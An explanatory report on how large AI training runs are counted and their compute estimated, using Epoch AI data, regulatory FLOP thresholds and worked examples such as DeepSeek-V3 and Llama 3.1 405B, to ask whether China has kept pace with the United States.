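# Counting Large AI Training Runs by Country, and Whether China Has Kept Pace with the United States

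## What counts as a large training run

A training run is one continuous effort to train a new AI model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Researchers keep public lists of the largest known runs, with each run's estimated size and its developer's country. Analysts use these lists to compare countries, most often China and the United States. Whether China appears to have kept pace depends partly on the number of runs counted, which changes a great deal with the minimum size for inclusion.

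### What happens in a run

A modern AI model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, checks the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model is given a stretch of text and has to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers now usually repeat this over trillions of tokens.

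This long first stage is called pre-training. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training refines the base model for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. Human raters can decide which answers are good, or a program can check them in mathematics or code.

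One pre-training run can lead to dozens of derived models, so a count of runs needs a rule for whether to include them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains the main public database of AI models, leaves them out when it counts runs above a given size. The institute's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one entry in the projections, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. The full database does include fine-tuned models. In November 2026, 709 of its records named a base model, so counting rows can overstate the number of runs.

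Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They recommended measuring pre-training alone. That advice is now somewhat dated, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computation when models are used. Epoch AI defines a model's training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning. This excludes experiments and failed attempts, although companies use a lot of computation on them to find the best recipe before a big run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

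### FLOP and the three thresholds

The unit of size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip makers give a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and multiplying that speed by the running time gives the total FLOP. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second for this kind of work. One A100 running at top speed for a week performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP.

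Most counts of large runs use a threshold of 10^23, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The table lists a well-known model beside each threshold, with estimates by Epoch AI for all three models. The last column extends the A100 example.

| Threshold | A familiar model above it | Estimated training compute | A100 chips needed to reach the threshold in a week at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Llama 2 70B (Meta, July 2023) | about 8×10^23 FLOP | about 530 |
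| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 2.1×10^25 FLOP | about 53,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | 4.6×10^26 FLOP | about 530,000 |

In practice, large runs achieve 30–50% of the chips' top speed, so a developer needs two to three times as many chips, or two to three times as long, as it would at top speed.

Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimated in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that a training run of 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 cloud prices. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. These sums seem less of a barrier every year. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre in the world had enough computing power for more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month.

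Regulators also use these round numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), which also treat 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10^22 for that purpose, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required companies to notify the government of larger runs. Models do not suddenly change at any of these thresholds.

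A fixed threshold also stops singling out the largest runs over time. The computation used to train the largest language models (those in the top five at release) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 5, 2026). In September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A run just above 10^23 FLOP would have been among the largest in the world in 2020, but it uses only about one five-thousandth as much computation as Grok 4.

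### Why size stands in for capability

People count FLOP because capability is hard to measure and FLOP are comparatively easy. Researchers have found scaling laws, which show that a model's loss, its average error at prediction, falls as the computation spent on training rises. A lower loss tends to go with better results on practical tasks. FLOP also have two advantages that no test of ability has. According to Heim and Koessler, developers can work out the figure before a run starts, and outsiders, such as the owners of the data centre, can verify it.

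Heim and Koessler call training compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities". Training methods improve, so a newer model needs fewer FLOP to reach the level of an older one. The two researchers cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in pre-training would. Grok 4 fits the proxy poorly, since evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, as Transformer reported. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a more extreme example, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks (standard tests) with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this largely by pruning and cleaning the training data.

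Results on several benchmarks may not hold on all of them, and two counterexamples do not overturn a relationship between computation and performance that has held across many orders of magnitude. They do limit what one can infer from it. A model trained with a thousand times more computation than another from the same year is very probably better, but a threefold difference is only weak evidence of which model is better.

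### How the lists began

The first lists of large training runs were short. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, listed 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In 2021 another researcher, Lyzhov, added seven newer models. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, so Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled.

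*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) then examined 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. It found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, and about every ten months for the largest models since late 2015. It attributed the disagreement with the earlier work to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. The choice of which models to include had therefore been enough to change the result from rapid growth to no growth. Anyone who splits such a list by country has the same problem, with even fewer models in each group.

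Epoch AI took over and expanded this dataset. In April 2024 it published its first list with a fixed threshold, in which Rahman and colleagues identified 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might be above it but lacked published details. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had passed this threshold in 2017. The next two models to pass it, GPT-3 and Google's chatbot Meena, came in 2020. (The report's summary gives 11 for 2020, which is inconsistent with its text.) Developers released 21 such models in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Rahman and colleagues also expected the largest models to pass 10^26 FLOP during 2024 if the trend continued. Epoch AI estimates that the first to do so was Grok 3, released in February 2025.

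### Epoch AI's database and its overlapping sets

On November 27, 2026, Epoch AI's database held 3,731 models, but only 1,429 of them (38%) had a figure for training compute. The next section explains how Epoch AI's staff arrive at these figures and how far they can be trusted. The institute defines three subsets of the database, and a model can belong to any number of them, from none to all three.

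- Notable models (1,128 on that date) stand out for some reason other than size alone: a state-of-the-art result, many citations, over a million monthly users, historical importance or a high training cost. The required number of citations is 1,000 on the Epoch AI data page of November 2026 and 5,000 in the Epoch AI documentation of June 2026. Staff can also add models at their discretion.
- Large-scale models are those with more than 10^23 FLOP. The database flags 521, but the flag covers models that "may have been" this large as well as those with a solid estimate.
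- Frontier models (138) were among the five largest by training compute when they came out.

Epoch AI now defines "frontier" models as the five largest of their day, but in July 2026 it still used the ten largest, so older counts of frontier models include more models than current ones. The set also goes back decades, because a model from the 1990s could rank in the top five of its day with a tiny fraction of 10^23 FLOP.

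Many large-scale models are not notable. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. A country whose developers release many mid-sized models that aren't notable will therefore look stronger in the large-scale set than in the notable one. The November 2026 total of 521 is comparable to the April 2024 total of 167 confirmed and possible models. Comparing it with the 81 confirmed models alone would exaggerate the growth. None of these counts include models known only to their developers.

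Two other widely used sources draw on the same database. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses Epoch AI's large-scale file, last retrieved on August 19, 2026. Stanford HAI takes its yearly model counts from a February 12, 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's notable models, and warns that the set is "not a census". Because the three sources share data, their agreement about China and the United States is not independent confirmation. Any differences between them probably come from theснapshot date, the choice of set, or the rule for assigning a model to a country.

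### Three meanings of keeping pace

In the simplest sense, a country keeps pace if it carries out as many large training runs as its rival. Whether it does can depend on the threshold for a large run. Suppose one country has forty models trained with 2×10^23 FLOP each, and another has a single model trained with 5×10^26. The first country leads by forty to one at a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but trails by one to zero at 10^25, and the single large run used more than 60 times as much computation as the other forty combined. The result also depends on whether the count is cumulative, as at Our World in Data, or covers one year. A cumulative total still shows an early lead long after the yearly numbers have evened out.

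Keeping pace can also refer to the size of the largest runs, which is naturally compared as a ratio or a delay. With the largest runs growing fivefold each year, a country whose largest run is a tenth the size of the leader's is about 17 months behind. If the ratio stays at one to ten, the country's runs grow as fast as the leader's but never catch up. Not everyone would call that keeping pace, so anyone making a claim about size should specify whether it concerns the level or the rate of growth.

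Another measure is the performance of the resulting models, which is what most users and governments care about. Analysts measure it with benchmarks, or with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose highest value has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A model can perform better than is typical for the size of its training run. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so obtains some of its abilities with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation requires a stronger model to learn from and cannot by itself advance the state of the art. A developer that relies on it can stay close behind the leader with much smaller runs, for as long as the leader keeps releasing models.

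## How the compute of a run is estimated

Some developers publish the total FLOP of a training run, and Epoch AI's staff can copy the figure. Most don't, so the staff estimate it from other public information: the size of the model and of its training data, the chips and how long they ran, the cost, or, if there is nothing better, the model's test scores. The estimates get less certain roughly in that order. A twofold error can change a count only when the model is near a threshold, and several well-known models lie within a factor of two of 10^25 FLOP.

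### Counting the operations

For a language model the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Running one token through the network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The computer then works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

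Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an easy case, because it is a dense model, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8×10^25. This is weak confirmation, since Meta's engineers may well have used the same formula.

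The formula leaves out the compute used by attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others in the same text. This compute rises with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the short formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. The detailed calculation gave 4.06×10^25 FLOP, so the short formula's estimate was about 6% too low. Only about 5% of this model's training used very long texts. If developers trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more, the short formula would no longer be accurate enough.

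Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Only the active parameters, the ones a token actually uses, belong in the formula. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

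The parameter count in a press release is a poor guide to the size of a run. Using the total of 671 billion by mistake would give 6×10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too much and more than Llama 3.1 405B. *UberWeb* (2026) gives 1.3×10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The same mistake would raise that figure to about 4×10^25.

The amount of training data matters as much as the number of parameters. Qwen3-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is tiny by current standards, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* therefore estimates its training compute at 3.7×10^23 FLOP, well over the 10^23 threshold.

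The 6 in the formula is an approximation, and it can be a rough one for mixture-of-experts models. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which has 52 billion active parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, comes to 2.2×10^24 FLOP by this formula. Tencent's engineers proposed a different one that gives 3.5×10^24, or 60% more. Epoch AI adopted the higher figure, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a copy of its working table, apparently from early 2025, with staff notes on each estimate.

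### Counting the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Developers often leave it out of their papers, so *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, ranks this approach below counting operations when both are possible. The guide's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. OpenAI reported that the run took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI's staff assumed that it used 16-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak is 125 trillion FLOP per second, and that utilisation was 30%. This gave an estimate of 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

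Meta reported utilisation of 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, depending on the stage of training. During one stage, 16,384 H100 chips each performed 400 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, the run's 3.8×10^25 FLOP would take about 67 days without interruptions. This seems plausible, since Erben and colleagues say that large runs usually take two to four months.

The compute of DeepSeek-V3 is harder to estimate, although DeepSeek published more than most companies. Its cluster had 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. The missing inputs are utilisation and peak speed, which depends on the length of the numbers used and the version of the chip. Halving the length of the numbers makes them less precise but typically doubles the speed. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers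 for much of the training and longer ones for the rest. The H800 is sold as a plug-in card (PCIe) and as a faster server module (SXM).

The table shows the utilisation at which the hardware method gives the same 3.3×10^24 FLOP as the operation count.

| Assumed peak of one H800 | FLOP per second | Utilisation needed for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 9.9×10^14 | 35% |
| 8-bit numbers, PCIe version | 1.5×10^15 | 23% |
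| 8-bit numbers, SXM version | 2.0×10^15 | 17% |

Written out for the first row, the calculation is 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9×10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 3.3×10^24.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that the run used 23% of its chips' peak 8-bit throughput, assuming that DeepSeek had the PCIe version. DeepSeek's own *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) later described the chips as the SXM version, which lowers the figure to 17%. This is below the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical, partly because a run that does only some of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers cannot come close to the full 8-bit peak. Measured against the 16-bit peak, the figure is 35%, which is within the typical range.

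Some people doubted that a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 could have come from only 3×10^24 FLOP, since Llama 3 70B took about twice as much and does significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI replied that DeepSeek-V3 has important design improvements that the Llama model lacks. The agreement between the two methods also supports DeepSeek's account, but only weakly, because the company reported both the hours and the number of tokens, and its figures could be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

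Epoch AI's table gives a third figure, 4.56×10^24. The staff noted the operation count but calculated this figure from the whole project's chip-hours (2.788 million), the PCIe peak and an assumed utilisation of 30%. It is 39% higher than the operation count, and using it departs from the institute's stated preference. With 50% utilisation, which the staff treated as an upper bound, the result would be 7.6×10^24. All of these figures lie between 10^23 and 10^25, so the choice among them doesn't change how DeepSeek-V3 is counted, but it would affect a comparison of its size with that of an American model.

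Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates from Epoch AI's data and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Two of the study's four co-authors, Heim and Sevilla, also wrote earlier work that this field relies on, so the study is not fully independent. When both results are available, Epoch AI's staff sometimes take the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which differs from each by the same factor. For Llama 3.1 70B, they estimated 6.3×10^24 from operations and just under 10^25 from hardware, and entered 7.9×10^24.

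The hardware method covers everything the chips did, including work that the formula misses, so a hardware figure far above the operation count may point to training that the developer hasn't described. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies for both figures.

Epoch AI does not adjust for precision in either method, so a FLOP counts the same however many bits each number has. Erben and colleagues think this matters little, because models trained with the same number of FLOP perform almost equally well at 16 and 32 bits. But a developer who switches to numbers with fewer bits can complete a larger run on the same chips.

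### Working back from the cost

Sometimes the only public number is a price. Dividing it by the hourly price of a chip gives the chip-hours, and the rest is the hardware method again:

training compute ≈ (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI uses the same equation in reverse to convert FLOP into dollars. For this it assumes 15–35% utilisation in pre-training, lower than the 30–50% in its guide. The choice of range alone can change an estimate by a factor of two.

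Mistral Large, a French model from February 2024, shows that small changes in the inputs can move a model across the 10^25 FLOP line. Mistral reportedly spent less than €20 million on it. At €1.90 an hour, €20 million buys about 10.5 million hours on H100 chips, which at 30% utilisation gives 1.12×10^25 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models* records this figure, which is 12% above the line. But €20 million was an upper limit. At €17 million, or at 26% utilisation, the model would fall below the line, and there is no particular reason to prefer the inputs that put it above.

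Vaguer statements about cost give only a range for compute. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. In this case, even the lower end of that ninefold range is above 10^25.

The other difficulty is knowing what the money paid for. DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.576 million for V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It excludes earlier research and test runs, which is correct for estimating the training run. But because the figure was calculated from the chip-hours, estimating compute from it only recovers a number that was already public. Other companies' reported budgets may include salaries, data or failed experiments, in which case the cost method will overestimate the FLOP used to train the model.

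### Imputing compute from benchmarks

The developers of many of the best-known models publish neither the architecture nor the hardware. For these models, Epoch AI uses benchmark imputation, which estimates from a model's test scores how much compute its training probably took.

The staff first collect scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, both sets of multiple-choice exam questions, for models whose training compute they know. For each test, they fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the relation between compute and score. Scores stay low for small runs, rise for medium ones and level off near the maximum. To estimate the training compute of a model whose compute is undisclosed, the staff find the compute that matches its score on each curve and take the median. If a model's scores on three tests corresponded to 2×10^25, 3×10^25 and 6×10^25 FLOP, its entry would be 3×10^25 FLOP.

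The S-curve is almost flat near the top, so a difference of a point or two in the score can mean a very large difference in compute. Old tests that every good model passes are therefore of little use for estimating compute.

The curves also shift as training methods improve, so curves fitted to old, inefficient models would overestimate the compute used to train newer ones. To limit this error, Epoch AI used only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It gave no estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models whose compute Epoch AI was imputing, because the estimate would probably have been too high.

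Epoch AI tested the method's accuracy with a leave-one-out test. Its staff took a model whose compute they knew, removed it from the data, refitted the curves and compared the imputed value with the real one. They also held out the three Llama 3 models together.

| Model held out | Actual FLOP | Imputed FLOP | Imputed ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
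| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (family held out) | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family held out) | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B (family held out) | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

The imputed values were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is reasonably accurate for a quantity that ranges over many orders of magnitude, but errors of this size can easily put a model on the wrong side of a sharp threshold. Qwen2.5 72B, another Alibaba model, used 7.9×10^24 FLOP, and the method estimated 1.5×10^25. If Alibaba had not published the details, China would have been wrongly credited with a run above 10^25 FLOP. The method also put Llama 3 70B above 10^25, so it misclassified two of the five models that were actually below the threshold. Both estimates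 for the 405B model were correctly above it.

The method overestimated the compute of all three Chinese models in the test. Three models are far too few to establish a bias, and the overestimate for Llama 3 70B was larger than for two of them. Still, we should expect the method to overestimate compute for any developer that gets unusually good performance from each FLOP, because it can't distinguish a more efficient training run from a larger one. We should expect the same for models that owe part of their ability to distillation from a stronger model.

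Some entries that matter for the national totals depend on this method. GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has an imputed figure of 3.6×10^25 FLOP. An error as large as the one for DeepSeek-V2 would mean the model used less than 8×10^24 FLOP. The American model Claude 3 Opus has an imputed figure of 1.6×10^25 FLOP, so even an average error could put it below the threshold. Epoch AI has some other evidence for this model, which it considers similar to GPT-4 in training compute.

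Imputing compute from benchmark scores does not work for reasoning models. A model such as OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which raises its scores. The scores then reflect computation during use as well as in training, and a curve fitted to ordinary models cannot separate the two. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for o1. It lists the model as probably above 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI likely built it on something at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for a run of that size. Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so imputation is least useful for the models that developers disclose little about.

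Using imputed figures to study how performance depends on compute would also be circular, because the figures are themselves estimated from performance. Epoch AI tells users to filter them out of any such analysis. The same caution applies to asking whether a country's models perform better than the size of its training runs would suggest.

### Confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each entry one of three labels, each representing a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. If a developer reports everything except utilisation, the entry is still Confident, because the plausible range of utilisation is narrow. MedBERT, a medical language model, is labelled Likely because its developers gave the chip and the training time but not the number format, which could change the result fourfold.

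The confidence label covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain. A Speculative entry may therefore have a fairly good compute figure but a guessed dataset size. GPT-4 is labeled Speculative, which taken literally would allow anything from 7×10^23 to 6.5×10^26 FLOP around the estimate of 2.1×10^25. Epoch AI's calculation for GPT-4 gives a much narrower 90% interval, from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25. That interval still extends below 10^25, although many people treat GPT-4 as the standard example of a run above that level.

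The institute's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels ("High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative"), which do not always match the notes in the working table. The list labels ByteDance's Doubao-pro High-precision, at 2.5×10^25 FLOP, apparently because the staff calculated the figure from parameters and tokens. According to the notes, the parameter count of 500 billion comes from a post on a Chinese investors' site. The staff derived the token count of 8.35 trillion from a claim that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of data and used a tenth of it. The working table labels the entry Speculative, which seems right.

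The figure for Zhipu AI's GLM-4 (1.2×10^25 FLOP) is also labelled High-precision on the list. Zhipu AI disclosed about ten trillion training tokens, but the 200 billion parameters are an outside guess for which, according to the notes, no source was found. With fewer than about 167 billion parameters, GLM-4 would not have passed 10^25 FLOP. Operation counting is the most accurate method when the inputs are real, but it can be less accurate than imputation when they are rumours. A label that records only the method does not show which kind of input was used.

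### What belongs to the run

All these methods assume that one knows where a run begins and ends. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because much of the computation goes into producing answers for the model to learn from. The formula with the factor of 6 covers the computation used to learn from a token, but not the computation used to generate the many attempts that the model may then discard.

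The Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case of using compute to generate training data. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its games against itself, and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from that move. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would include the games, because the moves depended on the state of the program at the time and would have been much less useful for training anything else.

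With language models, even the amount of reinforcement learning is uncertain. *Compute-intensive models* adds 6.1×10^23 FLOP for the step from DeepSeek-V3 to the reasoning model R1, and Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of R1's compute. DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000 on 512 H800 chips (Çelebi, 2025, *DeepSeek releases R1 model trained for $294,000 on 512 H800 GPUs*). This can only cover the training after V3, since V3 alone cost over $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which would make the total roughly 3×10^22 to 2×10^23 FLOP, depending also on the number format. If DeepSeek's figure is complete, the estimate of 6.1×10^23 FLOP was at least three times too high.

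Sources also disagree on whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another AI model. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, because a developer can reuse the text for other models, as with text written by people. They acknowledge that a recital of the EU's AI Act suggests counting it, since the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model. The European Commission's guidelines do count it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Epoch AI's guide has no rule on it. A company could therefore report a run to the Commission as above 10^25 FLOP while a database that excludes this computation correctly lists the same model as below that threshold.

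DeepSeek-V3 also learned from an early model of the R1 series during post-training. DeepSeek reports only 5,000 chip-hours for this stage, 0.2% of the total, which is surely too little to include training the teacher. Erben and colleagues would count a teacher's compute only when it produces material specific to the model being trained. They would leave out the compute used to create a teacher that stays fixed, because nobody knows how to divide one model's training compute among all the models that learn from it.

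Compute is more ambiguous when a developer combines models. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model, the total could reasonably be counted as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component, although they admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute.

Training after pre-training can be big enough to count as a large run by itself at the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Erben and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5×10^23 FLOP, which is 1% of its pre-training compute but more than three times the threshold. Epoch AI leaves fine-tuned models out of its threshold counts. Otherwise, every developer that thoroughly fine-tunes a very large model would gain an extra entry at 10^23 FLOP, even if it had never pre-trained a model.

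## How runs are found and assigned to a country

Epoch AI's staff have to find the model a training run produced before they can estimate the run's compute. *Inclusion*, the part of Epoch AI's documentation that sets the database's entry criteria, requires reliable documentation that the model exists and that its developer has trained it. A separate rule determines the model's country, and that rule differs between the main sources and even between Epoch AI's own charts.

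### The search above 10^25 FLOP

For its 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI started with developers known to have enough chips for a run of that size. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, the only Chinese company among them. It briefly checked the other developers in the notable-models database.

To find lesser-known developers, the staff searched common benchmarks, public leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish model weights. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese developers, the staff used two leaderboards that focus on China, CompassRank and CompassArena, and examined every model that scored above models trained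 with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B and the Chinese model Yi-Lightning.

This method finds high-performing models more reliably than large ones. If a company used 2×10^25 FLOP on a run that went badly, the model could score below the cutoff and never become a candidate.

Video models have no standard benchmarks, so the staff compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen in user preference tests, and both developers had plenty of chips, so the staff listed both models. The Chinese models Kling and Seedance also performed well, but the staff placed them among 22 models that are probably but not certainly below the threshold, partly because of the chips available to their developers. This is a reasonable way to guess about a single model, but it builds assumptions about chip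 supply into the count, so chip supply cannot later serve as a fully independent check on it.

### The search above 10^23 FLOP

Many more developers can afford a run of 10^23 FLOP, and some of them get no coverage in English. For the April 2024 list, Rahman and colleagues checked the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 results on Papers With Code, a site that collected machine-learning papers. They also checked every model on the site with at least a billion parameters, and every model that large on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads.

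They then searched the web in 15 languages other than English, reading the top 100 results for three to six keywords in each. For Chinese, they translated phrases such as "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" with Google Translate and entered them into Baidu, China's most popular search engine. These searches found many large models they had not known about. They also checked SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, two leaderboards for Chinese-language tests. Searching the academic literature added no large models to those they had already found. A list compiled from English-language sources and academic papers would therefore have undercounted China's runs, perhaps by a lot.

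Rahman and colleagues planned to automate the search and cover five of the 15 languages each month, so that each was searched every three months. Epoch AI now describes a weekly automated search that uses Google's search interface, with manual additions by staff, and does not mention Baidu. Major models should appear within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months. The latest few months of any count are therefore incomplete, especially for obscure developers.

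In an analysis of Chinese and non-Chinese models based on data from January 2025, Epoch AI said its coverage of Chinese models might still be worse, despite a focused effort to improve it. Its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites. They thought the problem was limited for frontier models. This seems right, because a Chinese model among the largest of its time will appear on leaderboards and in the foreign press, while a run of 2×10^23 FLOP by a Chinese telecoms company may appear in neither. Gaps in coverage therefore probably lower China's count more at 10^23 FLOP than at 10^25.

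Open publication favours China in the count. In April 2024, 12 of the 19 Chinese models on the list had downloadable weights, compared with 26 of the 62 others. Anyone can find such a model and check its parameter count, which makes it easier to confirm that its training run was above the threshold.

### One run, several models

Epoch AI does not count variants of a base model separately, since a popular downloadable model could otherwise add dozens of entries to its country's total. Applying this rule requires knowing which base model each variant came from, which developers do not always disclose. DeepSeek stated that it built R1 on V3, so Epoch AI can treat the two as one run. OpenAI has not said which base models it used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, and Epoch AI's 2025 list has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. If OpenAI built both reasoning models on GPT-4o, the list counts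 one pre-training run three times. American developers' secrecy is usually a reason to think their runs are undercounted, but here it could cause overcounting.

Different sizes in one model family can each come from a separate pre-training run. When a family has several sizes or checkpoints, the database preferentially includes the version with the most compute, and adds others if they are notable themselves. This can leave out runs above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that even Alibaba's tiny Qwen3-1.7B exceeds. The number of database entries can therefore be higher or lower than the number of runs, and omitted sizes affect the count most at the low threshold.

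The 2025 list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, whose training had not finished. Meta had already described the model publicly, and the staff entered a preliminary estimate of 5.2×10^25 FLOP. A similar run that a rival had not disclosed would have had no entry.

### The notability filter

Many comparisons of China and the United States use only Epoch AI's notable models. For its January 2025 analysis, Epoch AI switched to the full database because Chinese models had historically been less likely to qualify as notable.

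The criteria suggest several reasons for this. A model can qualify by being the best in the world at some task, but not by coming a close second. The benchmark also needs some recognition, such as 100 citations or at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, which a new Chinese-language test may lack. Few recent papers will have enough citations to qualify that way.

A model can also qualify on cost if it cost at least $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If the most expensive run had cost $500 million, the minimum would be $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported for V3. As long as the most expensive runs are American, growth in American spending makes it harder for Chinese models to qualify on cost, even if Chinese developers spend as much as before.

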